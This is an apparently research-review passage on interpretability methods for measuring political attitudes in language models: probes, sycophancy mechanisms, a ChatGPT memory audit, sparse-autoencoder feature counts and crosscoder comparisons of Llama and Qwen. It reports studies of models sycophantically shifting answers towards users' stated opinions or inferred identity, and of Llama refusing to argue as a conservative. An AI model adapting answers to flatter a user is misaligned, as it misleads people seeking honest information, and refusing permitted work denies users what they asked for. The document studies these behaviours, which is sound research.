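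The same probe worked for some changes of character but not all. System prompts such as "You are passionate about cheese" produced new scores that were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (0.11), yet the probe's predictions from the new activations had a correlation of 0.63 with the new scores. The correlation was 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 for a lover of beauty who despises maths, though these characters may share some preferences with the default. It was only 0.38 for a villain, and the probe failed for a sadist (−0.16), whose favourite tasks were the harmful ones that the default avoids. A probe trained on the villain did much better on the sadist (0.68).

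Steering had a weaker effect. The researchers took 300 pairs of tasks on which the model's choice varied, then added the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At best, this changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore has some influence on close choices, but other parts of the network must account for much of the model's choice. Nobody seems to have trained such a probe on agreement with political statements.

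### The user's opinion comes before the answer

Models also adapt to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models the Political Compass Test with a default prompt, then with the asker identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican, and found that answers shifted substantially for the conservative. It argues that audits may partly measure a response to the kind of person the model infers is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such *sycophancy*, which is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them. But a model that leans left for other reasons could also adjust its answers for a conservative, so the shift alone doesn't show that the default prompt made the model assume a progressive user.

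*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* shows how a stated opinion reaches the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It used three versions of multiple-choice science questions:

- a plain version, which the model answers correctly, say with D;
- a version in which the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to the wrong answer B;
- a version without an opinion in which the letters B and D have changed places, so that B is now correct.

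The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into the runs with swapped letters and a stated opinion, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model returned to D. With swapped letters, copying did almost nothing in Llama up to layer 16 and had a sharp effect from layer 17, so the answer reaches the last token at about layer 17. With a stated opinion, copying began to restore D at around layer 12. The last token therefore already carried some information about the opinion, although the logit lens showed no preference for any letter until layer 17. In the other two models, information about the opinion also reached the last token before the answer, which appeared at layers 18 and 28.

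A few early attention heads in Llama carry the user's opinion. On questions the model had answered sycophantically, replacing the outputs of four heads with those from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters, and again when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads don't just copy a letter.

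The early heads also don't seem to carry the answer itself. Moving an early head's output to an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only a fifth as much as moving the output of the later heads that retrieve answers. The early heads probably mark which option the user prefers, and the later ones retrieve it.

These were factual questions, chosen because the user's opinion had changed the answer. On a survey question, a user who says "I think the economy matters more" names an option in much the same way, so the same heads may be involved. A user who says only "I'm a Republican" doesn't name an option. When users just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest heads were the same, which suggests that less explicit influence can work through different heads.

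Behaviour also differs between the two kinds of cue. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 instruct models comment on 450 short news items. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, and others included a first-person opinion without an identity. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right). These figures give the difference between a model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users:

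| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's answers moved strongly towards the views it predicted for the user's group but away from the opinion the user stated. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to the user's group and susceptibility to the user's stated opinion had a correlation of −0.76.

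The identity effect may sometimes be role-play rather than flattery. The prompt described the user's background, asked the model for an opinion on the news item and told it not to mention the user's persona or social category. Some models may have taken this as a request to speak as a member of the user's group.

### Memory in ChatGPT

Outsiders can't trace any of this inside ChatGPT, but they can compare its answers to different people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports an audit of 160 users in five American states during the four days before the midterm elections. A browser extension asked each person's own account about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic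 side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told which ones had used memory.

ChatGPT was asked twice with memory on and twice with it off, so that its ordinary variation could be subtracted. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers in the same setting did. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. These results are preliminary.

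On average, then, memory would push the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican apart by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is small, but it may understate the user's effect, because ChatGPT can often see a person's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit also can't show what in the memory caused the shift. It could be a stated opinion, a sign of the user's identity or the topics the user tends to ask about. Researchers could test each of these separately in an open-weight model.

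### Comparing models with the same speaker and user

Models still disagree when the prompt specifies the speaker. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys. They always instructed the models to answer as a human being, but worded this instruction in 30 ways. Under the neutral wordings, the models' average positions on the scale from survival to self-expression values ranged from 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o mini. Two models got no position because they refused some questions.

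For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with the spread between models:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The first two terms are the standard deviations of a model's answers across repeated runs and across wordings, and the third is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and in those cases a single answer is weak evidence of how a model differs from the others. The positions above are more reliable because they are averages over ten neutral wordings, so the differences between them may well be real. But the prompts didn't specify the user, and a warmer or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the study's two-dimensional map.

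The same prompt may also lead different models to assume different speakers. In Llama 3.1 8B, even asking the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant raised the correlation between words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes from 0.02, with no system prompt, to 0.21.

Specifying the user raises another problem, because models adapt to users by different amounts. These invented logit gaps are for supporting a tax on the rich, with the same speaker throughout:

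| User in the prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Progressive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Conservative | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The models nearly agree when they answer a progressive but differ widely when they answer a conservative. When the user's politics are stated, the difference averages 0.6, half the original, but neither half is a fixed gap between the models. Much of the disagreement arises because Model 2 adapts more to the user and because its default answer is close to the one it gives conservatives.

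Fu and colleagues came closest to measuring this with real models. They gave five of their models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and combined it with the user's identity and opinion. The persona changed a model's stance but had little effect on how far the user moved it, explaining 11% to 25% of the variation in stance and at most 1.3% of the variation in movement.

However, this analysis treated each model separately. To find which differences between the models persist, researchers would have to analyse all five together and separate three kinds of difference: those that remain for every speaker and user, those in how models play a given speaker, and those in how they adapt to a given user. No published study appears to have done this for political survey questions.

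## Comparing models from different developers

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B may still disagree on the democracy question after a researcher has fixed the speaker, the user and the order of the options. If they were two versions of one model, the researcher could subtract one set of activations from the other and study the difference. This doesn't work for models from different developers. Their vectors may differ in length. A position in the residual stream has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B and 2,880 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their tokenizers may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Even when the vectors have the same length, as in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the models don't share axes.

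### Distances, maps and dictionaries

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by comparing distances inside each model. If a matrix *Q* rotates all of a model's activations, the distance between any two prompts *i* and *j* stays the same:

$$\lVert Qx_i - Qx_j \rVert = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

They could therefore measure the distance between every pair of survey questions in Llama, do the same in Qwen, and correlate the two lists. Robbani used this approach to compare a model with a survey. But comparisons of whole representations often give only an overall measure of similarity, as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would not show which concepts account for the remaining difference.

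Distances are more informative if some prompts have a known political position, such as a tax question asked with a progressive speaker and with a conservative one. If the activation without a speaker is 3 units from the progressive version and 5 from the conservative one in Llama, but 5 and 3 in Qwen, then Llama's default is probably on the progressive side and Qwen's on the conservative side. Distances still would not show a difference like the one in the earlier tax example, where the later layers of Models 1 and 3 used the same left-right position in opposite ways.

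A second method is to learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. The researcher runs both models on the same *N* texts and finds the matrix *T* and the vector *b* that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert T x_n^A + b - x_n^B \right\rVert^2$$

The researcher can then translate Llama's activation into Qwen's coordinates and subtract. From Llama to Qwen, *T* has 4,096² entries, or about 17 million, so a map fitted only to the 1,498 Pew questions could normally reproduce every Qwen activation on them exactly, leaving no difference to study. The researcher therefore has to fit the map on a much larger set of other texts. Even then, the map may hide part of the difference the researcher is looking for. If Qwen's activations lie slightly further towards one political side on all texts, *b* will include that shift and the subtraction will remove it.

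The third method describes both models in terms of features. Researchers can use a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and compare the features by meaning, or train one dictionary on both models.

### Counting features in Llama and Gemma

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025; revised June 2026) compares the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B using separate dictionaries. A language model wrote 1,000 two-choice questions to detect liberal views. Kabir used 874 of them to find steering directions and political features, and the other 126 to test the models. The models answered as themselves, as a liberal or as a conservative, and read liberal arguments, conservative arguments or none, for a total of nine conditions.

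When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, particularly on contentious social topics, whereas Gemma mostly complied. In a test of all layers, steering moved Gemma's probability of a liberal answer between 45% and nearly 100%, but Llama's only between 80% and 96%. Stronger steering to the right produced more conservative answers in Gemma and mainly more refusals in Llama.

People usually attribute such refusals to safety training. Kabir proposes that Llama lacks the internal representations it would need to argue as a conservative, and refuses because it can't do the task. The main evidence is that a statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama, on average. The abstract describes these as political features, but the count includes every feature that responded to the statement, whatever its meaning. Other counts in the paper give smaller ratios:

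| What Kabir counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per statement | not given | not given | 7.3 |
| Different features active across the 126 statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Features more often active for one side's answers | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
| Features more strongly active for one side's answers | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Features chosen for closer study | 71 | 16 | 4.4 |

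The third and fourth rows come closest to a count of political features, and Gemma has about twice as many in those rows. The main text doesn't make clear how the last selection reduced hundreds of features to 71 and 16.

### Are the two counts comparable?

A sparse autoencoder's makers decide how many features should be active at once, so a count of active features partly reflects their choice. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set this number to an average of 50 per token. Neuronpedia lists an average of 81 for the Gemma dictionary that Kabir names. From that difference alone, we would expect about 1.6 times as many active features in Gemma, even if the two models represented politics identically. A difference of that size is too small to explain a ratio of 7.3, but it could explain much of a ratio of 2.

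The dictionaries were also trained on different text. Kabir describes the two training sets as comparable and says the Gemma dictionary was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. This is probably a mistake, perhaps made because Neuronpedia lists the Pile for this dictionary. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models, and they state that the Pile is a different dataset. If one dictionary was trained on more political text, a larger share of its features would probably relate to politics.

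The dictionaries also come from different kinds of model. The Llama dictionary was trained on activations from the base model, and the Gemma one on activations from the instruct model as it processed documents wrapped in its chat format. He et al. tested whether their dictionaries still work on Llama's instruct version by replacing activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. For one dictionary from the middle of the network, this raised the prediction error by 0.090 in the instruct model on chats, compared with 0.162 in the base model. They caution that the increase may be smaller because chats are easier to predict from imperfect activations.

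The dictionary may miss some of what post-training added even if prediction error rises only slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features but also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. These could include features for adopting a persona or refusing a request. A dictionary trained on the base model would miss them in Llama, while the Gemma dictionary could have learned them.

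The start-of-text token may also have distorted the counts. Kabir recorded the token at which each feature was most active and left out features that responded to the start token. Neither dictionary was trained on activations at that token, which are unusually large in many models. If Llama's start token activates many features strongly, the count could omit features that also respond to political words.

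Even when two dictionaries are well matched, the number of features they contain for a topic doesn't measure how many concepts each model has, because a dictionary can divide the same concept into more or fewer features. In *Llama Scope*, a dictionary with 131,072 features had one for Brexit, whereas the closest match in a dictionary a quarter of the size was a general feature for historical movements. The larger dictionary would therefore give a higher count for the same model. Kabir's dictionaries are equally large, but they could still divide politics into more features in one model than in the other.

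Researchers could check much of this with little extra work. Google DeepMind published Gemma dictionaries at several levels of sparsity, so researchers could repeat the count with one whose average is closer to 50. They could also count the features that respond to recipes or weather reports. If Gemma's lead were as large on those topics, it would not be specific to politics.

Kabir also compared the quality of the features, which is harder to explain by differences in sparsity. GPT-4o-mini was given the public descriptions of the features active for each statement and asked to name the statement's topic. It could not do so in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma, and it rated Gemma's sets of features as more coherent. These results favour Kabir's account, but not decisively. A longer list of features is more likely to include a description that reveals the topic, and the descriptions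 come from automatic labelling, which may have worked better for one dictionary.

### What the ablation adds

An experiment on a single model avoids having to compare counts between models. Kabir set the 71 selected features in Gemma to zero and repeated the test with arguments in the prompt. Gemma had hardly ever refused before, but it refused much more often on most topics after the change. Its ability to follow political instructions therefore seems to depend on something in these features.

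The main text doesn't describe a control in which Kabir removed 71 other features that were about equally active. Without one, we can't tell whether Gemma refused because it had lost political content or because removing any 71 active features disrupts it. Kabir notes that the ablated model sometimes failed to follow instructions. The measure counts a missing answer as a refusal, so it doesn't separate these failures from actual refusals.

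The ablation is also weak evidence about why Llama refuses, because safety training can produce refusals as well as the kind of damage done to Gemma. To test the explanation on Llama, a researcher could remove the direction that drives its refusals. If Llama then argued well as a conservative, it already had the necessary representations.

Other findings suggest that Llama does have conservative representations. Tam got conservative text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B without steering and from the instruct version with steering. In the multilingual study of the Political Compass Test, the instruct model could be steered to the right in English without any refusals. That study steered attention heads rather than the residual stream and used different questions, so it doesn't contradict Kabir's measurements. But a model with a shortage of conservative representations should have been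 hard to steer there too. Kabir's results are good evidence that Llama and Gemma respond differently to the same political instructions, but they only weakly support the number of political features as the reason.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids the problem of two unequal dictionaries by learning a single one for both models. In the version by Lindsey and colleagues, originally described for several layers of one model, each feature has one strength *f<sub>i</sub>*, computed from both models' activations on the same text:

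$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature also has two directions, *d<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>* in model A and *d<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>* in model B, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct each model's activation:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

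A feature therefore counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same texts, whatever its direction in each. The models can have different axes and even vectors of different lengths. Training minimises

$$\lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

The last term penalises a feature separately for the length of its direction in each model, which discourages it from keeping a short, useless direction in a model that doesn't need it. To see whether a feature belongs to one model, researchers compare the two lengths:

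$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, a value near 1 means that only A does, and a value near 0 means that only B does.

The method can miss differences between models because it is biased towards shared features, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model that uses it. A feature shared by two models then lowers the total loss by 6, while an exclusive one lowers it by only 3. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the shared feature.

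Training can keep an exclusive feature because it is active more often, and such a feature usually combines several unrelated concepts. In small Claude models before and after fine-tuning, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. The pattern also appeared in artificial data when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true concepts, and disappeared when the dictionary had ample capacity. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any current dictionary can represent, so this bias is likely to affect any comparison of political features.

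### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to models with different architectures and changed it to reduce the bias. Their *dedicated-feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary in advance into features reserved for model A (*E<sub>A</sub>*), features reserved for model B (*E<sub>B</sub>*) and shared features (*S*). The loss becomes

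$$\left\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in E_A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in E_B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B \right\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

with constant offsets left out. A feature in *E<sub>A</sub>* plays no part in reconstructing model B, so it no longer competes with shared features for the same places. In place of the sparsity penalty, the crosscoder keeps only the most active features, 200 per token on average. *L*<sub>aux</sub> encourages features that have stopped responding to become active again.

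The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B had 131,072 features and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half of the text came from the web and half from chats. In the main version, about 6,550 features (5%) were exclusive to each model.

To pair the activations, an algorithm moves through both token sequences at once. If the next tokens spell the same text, it pairs them. If they don't, it extends the shorter piece until the texts match. For example, if "1989" is one token in the first model but "198" and "9" in the second, the algorithm joins "198" and "9" to get a match. It then pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", on the assumption that the last token has gathered information from the rest of the word. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts. Most of the eight failures involved chats with unusual characters, and two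 involved Korean, so researchers should repeat the check before they compare attitudes across languages.

In artificial data with known differences, the new version found more of the true exclusive concepts than the standard one but usually produced more false positives. Real models have no such answer key, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score*. They learned a linear map between the models, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's direction into the other model. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, on open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is

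$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

A feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't carry over. This can happen because the second model has no counterpart or because the map failed to find it. One of the paper's examples is a Llama feature for floating islands. The direction produced text about island resorts in Llama, but its translation produced endless repetitions of "the user is the user" in Qwen. The feature counts as highly exclusive, although Qwen can surely represent islands. Other features with the maximum score concern hiking trails, winter weather and the web framework Django. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that exclusivity refers to a particular representation, not to whether a model has a concept.

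### Llama against Qwen

The comparison found a feature in Qwen that they call alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Both had the maximum exclusivity score. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the training with smaller reserved sections (1% and 3%) and with different random starting points, which made five runs of the new version and one of the standard crosscoder:

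| Feature | Model | Dedicated-feature runs | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 5 of 5 | Found, less exclusive |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 | Not found |
| China's lending to poorer countries | Qwen | 3 of 5 | Not found |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen | 2 of 5 | Not found |
| Hong Kong's status | Qwen | 2 of 5 | Not found |

The five runs didn't produce identical features, so the five-out-of-five result is less exact than it sounds. The feature counted as party alignment responded to Chinese dissidents and religious persecution in one run and to authoritarian governments more broadly in another. In the run with a 3% section, the feature's description mentions the communist governments of both China and North Korea. All five runs show that Qwen represents this general subject in a way Llama doesn't match, but they don't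 identify one precise direction. They also all used the same two models.

A second comparison, of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method works consistently across models. It is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 8B, as its name indicates, and may have inherited the feature from it.

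The researchers tested what the features do by steering the models on 30 prompts about each subject and having Claude rate the replies. Amplifying the Chinese feature made Qwen's replies more favourable to the government. Suppressing it made Qwen more likely to discuss subjects it normally avoids, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Equivalent steering had almost no effect on Llama, though this result may also depend on how well the translation worked.

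The ratings combine refusal and pro-government attitude, which a survey researcher would want to separate because a refusal leaves a question unanswered, while a pro-government attitude leads the model to choose a particular option. On the five-point scale, a smooth refusal to discuss a sensitive topic scores 3 and obvious propaganda scores 5. A lower score after suppression may therefore mean that Qwen stopped refusing, not that it became less pro-government.

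Amplifying the American feature made Llama assert that the United States is superior to other countries, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Llama's usual answers to questions about national pride therefore don't seem to depend on the feature. It may be barely active on these questions, or other parts of the network may compensate when it is suppressed. The Chinese feature is more likely to help explain Qwen's ordinary answers, because removing it changed what Qwen said.

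Some of the pushes were also far stronger than any activation in the training data. The researchers defined a strength of 1 as a feature's highest activation in that data, and they tested strengths of up to 4 for the Chinese feature and up to 10 for the American one.

### The many features that explain nothing

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the features reserved for one model don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. False positives are hard to avoid because the crosscoder reserves about 6,550 features for each model, whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

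Qwen had 5,129 reserved features that were active and had a description matching the texts they responded to, and Llama had 4,133. Claude selected 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth examining, and the large majority concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and similar safety topics. Many appeared in both models' reserved sections. For example, each model had its own reserved feature for attempts to get around an AI's safety rules, although the two models refused such requests in much the same way. The researchers suspect that the models implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen similar pairs of features in models before and after fine-tuning.

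The political features don't show this duplication. The researchers found no feature for Chinese government narratives among those reserved for Llama, and none for American exceptionalism among those reserved for Qwen. Some other features had a clear political subject, but steering with them had no consistent effect. In Qwen, these concerned the Falun Gong movement and the origins of COVID-19. In Llama, one concerned Native American history and another responded to rhetoric that casts the media, Democrats and technology companies as enemies of conservative values. This last feature is further evidence that Llama has some distinctly conservative representations, though the comparison was with Qwen, not Gemma.

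Claude was instructed to flag potentially harmful content, such as discrimination, censorship and manipulation. It probably wouldn't have flagged a feature for an ordinary political attitude, such as support for higher taxes or a stronger welfare state, so the thousands of unexamined features may include some that matter for opinion surveys. The dictionary also reconstructs only about 82% of the variation in the activations, and the rest could contain differences too.

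University researchers could run a new search. Collecting the activations took about a day on three data-centre processors, and training each crosscoder took another day on one. The expensive part may be the labelling, which used roughly 500,000 requests to Claude Opus 4.1 per comparison. A survey researcher could make far fewer requests by labelling only the features active on the survey questions.

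Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these features came from. The Chinese feature could have come from deliberate censorship, pretraining on Chinese news, or both.

### From a feature to a gap in survey scores

A feature that only one model has, and that can push its text in a political direction, is a promising lead. To connect it to a gap between two models' survey scores, researchers would have to test several things, in an order that rules out the simplest explanations first:

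1. Confirm that the gap is real. Ask both models the same questions in fresh conversations, with the same speaker and user and with the options in several orders, and count refusals separately from neutral answers.
2. Read the feature's strength on those same prompts, at the positions that can affect the answer. A feature that is inactive there can't produce the gap.
3. Suppress the feature on those prompts and measure how much of the gap disappears. Do the same with other features of similar strength.
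4. Add the feature's effect to the other model, no more strongly than it naturally occurs in the first, and see whether the answers move towards the first model's.
5. Repeat the test with a newly trained dictionary and on questions that played no part in choosing the feature.
6. Look for the feature's origin in the base model, the checkpoints and, where they are public, the training data.

The third step produces the central number. If *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>B</sub>* are the two models' average logit gaps on a question, the share of the difference that the feature accounts for is

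$$1 - \frac{g_A^{\text{suppressed}} - g_B}{g_A - g_B}$$

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should be able to restrict criticism online, and the gap in favour of restriction is 0.9 in Qwen and −0.3 in Llama, a difference of 1.2 (these numbers are invented). If suppressing the feature lowers Qwen's gap to 0.3, the difference shrinks to 0.6, so the feature accounts for half of the original difference. If suppressing comparable features instead lowers Qwen's gap to 0.8 on average, they account for only about 8% of the difference, so most of the effect is specific to the original feature.

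The fourth step is the hardest with models from different developers, because an exclusive feature has no direction in the other model. The shared part of the dictionary offers a partial solution. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for three traits in Llama, including sycophancy, and found the ten shared features whose directions in Llama were most similar to each. They then built the equivalent for Qwen from the same ten features:

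$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the cosine similarity between feature *i* and the original direction in Llama. In the published examples, the translated directions produced recognisably similar behaviour in Qwen, such as lavish praise for the user. The evidence is a few sample replies, and none of the traits tested was political. If the method also works for a left-right direction, researchers could place both models on roughly the same scale and shift one of them along it by the difference between their positions.

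The studies by Kabir and by Jiralerspong and Bricken each cover part of this sequence. Kabir measured a difference in behaviour, recorded features on the same statements and removed some of those features, but measured how this affected refusals, not the gap between the two models' opinions. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their features in both models and across several training runs, but used prompts chosen to bring out the behaviour they were studying. Neither study reports how strongly its features respond to standard survey questions, or how much removing them would narrow a gap in survey scores.
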